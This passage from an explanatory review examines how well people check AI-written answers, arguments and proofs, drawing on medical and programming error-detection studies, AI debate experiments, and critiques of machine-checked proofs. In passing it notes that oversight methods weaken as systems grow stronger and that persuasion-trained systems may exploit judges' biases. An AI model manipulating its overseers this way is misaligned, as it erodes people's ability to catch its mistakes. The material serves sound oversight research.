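The last column covers only flawed material. An AI model checked whether each description matched the one on record, and some of the gap may come from experts describing the same problem differently. The surgery figures are probably higher than those for medical answers partly because the researchers left out sentences that the original reviewers had disagreed on.

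A clinician working alone detected 44% of the wrong medical answers (71 of 160) and wrongly flagged five of the 62 correct ones. Programmers who judged programs directly detected 98% of the faulty ones, and they had to support each rejection with a test case, an input on which the program fails. This fits the idea that test cases help but does not prove it, because the medical questions may have been harder. The researchers had chosen mostly questions that the model got wrong.

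Experts did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason, correctly describing the error in only 26% of them. A system that is usually right could therefore give bad reasons for a long time before anyone noticed.

The medical study also shows that a reader's expectations can affect their judgements. After the first 149 questions, the organisers told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. The one clinician who judged all the questions then agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who shared the questions among them, did not noticeably change how often they agreed with either.

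### Do people judge AI arguments better with help?

The newest large experiment modestly supports debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people without relevant expertise for several versions of a task in which each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements, taking three short turns each.

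Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, 38 (41%) chose correctly before the debate and 53 (58%) did afterwards. In another condition, 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend an assigned answer, which could be wrong. The number who chose correctly fell slightly, from 41 to 39.

The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but its final score is not clearly better than the 46 or so correct answers out of 92 expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. An earlier study using COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern, in which accuracy rose 6.9% after debate and fell 1.3% after a single adviser.

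Carro and colleagues also found that people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the pooled sample. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. AI judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate after a debate.

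An adviser that has to defend a wrong answer half the time is easy to improve on, but in practice people usually consult a system that gives its own best answer and is mostly right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this second kind of adviser with 192 people and an early OpenAI model. Each person answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, and the model's answer was right for exactly three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted all its answers.

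Participants rejected the model's answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, and in about 18% of the cases where it was right. So about 20% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. In 40 of the 72, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from information they gained by probing, or both.

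Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, doing research online made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

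People do better when AI help directs them to something specific. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested 204 people on cases in which a court may rule for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded. They checked whether the plaintiff's papers met a list of requirements. With AI help, they were faster and more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes.

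These experiments used factual questions or documents, so their percentages do not apply to research proofs or long safety arguments. The percentages may also overstate how well oversight would work on future systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games. Debate did better than the other methods, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger. Systems trained to persuade may also learn to exploit judges' biases.

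### Does belief depend on human readers?

Some critics doubt that better checking methods address the real problem. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem because others read, criticise, simplify and use it. A long, unreadable machine verification cannot go through this process. In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied the argument to OpenAI's October release.

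They raise three objections to formal proofs. The definitions may not mean what people intended. The checking software can fail, as when Lean accepted an AI-generated "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences, and an independent checker also missed the error. Even a correct proof is of little use if nobody can read it, because people learn only whether it was verified.

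*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) replies that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where that process would lead. Mathematicians can decide together to trust a computer check, as they did with the zeta function result.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends more of the original argument. Someone still has to judge whether a formal statement means what people intended. As automation improves, more depends on that judgement, and there is less independent evidence to support it.

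DeMillo and Lipton's point about scarce attention is strongest where no formal check exists, because readers then have no proof checker's kernel to rely on. Their point about usefulness matters less there, just as an engineer would like to understand why a bridge is safe but first needs to know that it is safe.

As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to present one result of their choice at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a talk would not certify the result, but the developer would risk its reputation. The test resembles a debate in which the audience chooses the objections. But it favours good speakers, and even an expert in the audience can miss a flaw, as Nick Katz did when Wiles lectured on his proof.

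### Can checking justify an AI-written proof?

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that a language model's proof cannot provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. They also argue that human checking cannot supply the missing justification.

Their first argument uses a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. An imaginary operation called "quus" gives the same answers as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number that nobody has used. No finite set of past sums can show whether a model has learned addition or quus. A model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.

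Past reliability therefore gives only probable support. Tanswell and Berg compare this to the Miller–Rabin primality test, which can prove that a number is not prime but can only show that a number is probably prime. With 20 rounds of random choices, the test would pass a non-prime number at most about once in a trillion times.

One objection is that people also learn addition from a finite number of examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture and have long experience of agreeing with each other, whereas models already behave in strange and unpredictable ways. But their argument applies mainly to proofs that nobody reads. If 2 + 2 = 5 appears on line 1,389, a careful reader can see the error without knowing what concept the model had learned.

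Their second argument is that readers may miss a model's mistakes. The writer Cory Doctorow uses the term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the main work and a person watches for its mistakes. People are bad at constant vigilance, especially when errors are rare, so a more reliable model could be harder to check. Tanswell and Berg add that mathematicians' checking habits are suited to human mistakes, while a model can go wrong anywhere and still sound authoritative.

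The evidence for their claim about errors is mixed. Abouzaid's impression of AI errors supports it, but most of the failed First Proof solutions went wrong in familiar ways. The problem of vigilance is more serious, but it makes a successful check less likely, not impossible. Once several experts have read and understood an AI-written proof, as happened with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, it is hard to say what justification they lack that readers of a human proof have. As Tanswell and Berg acknowledge, mathematicians also accept the classification of finite simple groups, a proof thousands of pages long that its contributors believe contains errors.

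Doubts about AI reasoning extend to formal proofs, since a model that translates an argument into Lean might add an assumption or prove a different statement. But Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and a person can read the statement, which is often short. A policy analysis has no equivalent list, so an extra assumption is much easier to miss.

People who oversee policy advice or safety arguments have never had mathematical certainty, so they need to know how often their reviewers would notice a mistake. They could find out by mixing arguments with known errors, like those in *FindTheFlaws*, into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many errors the reviewers catch. The errors would have to resemble those that current systems make.
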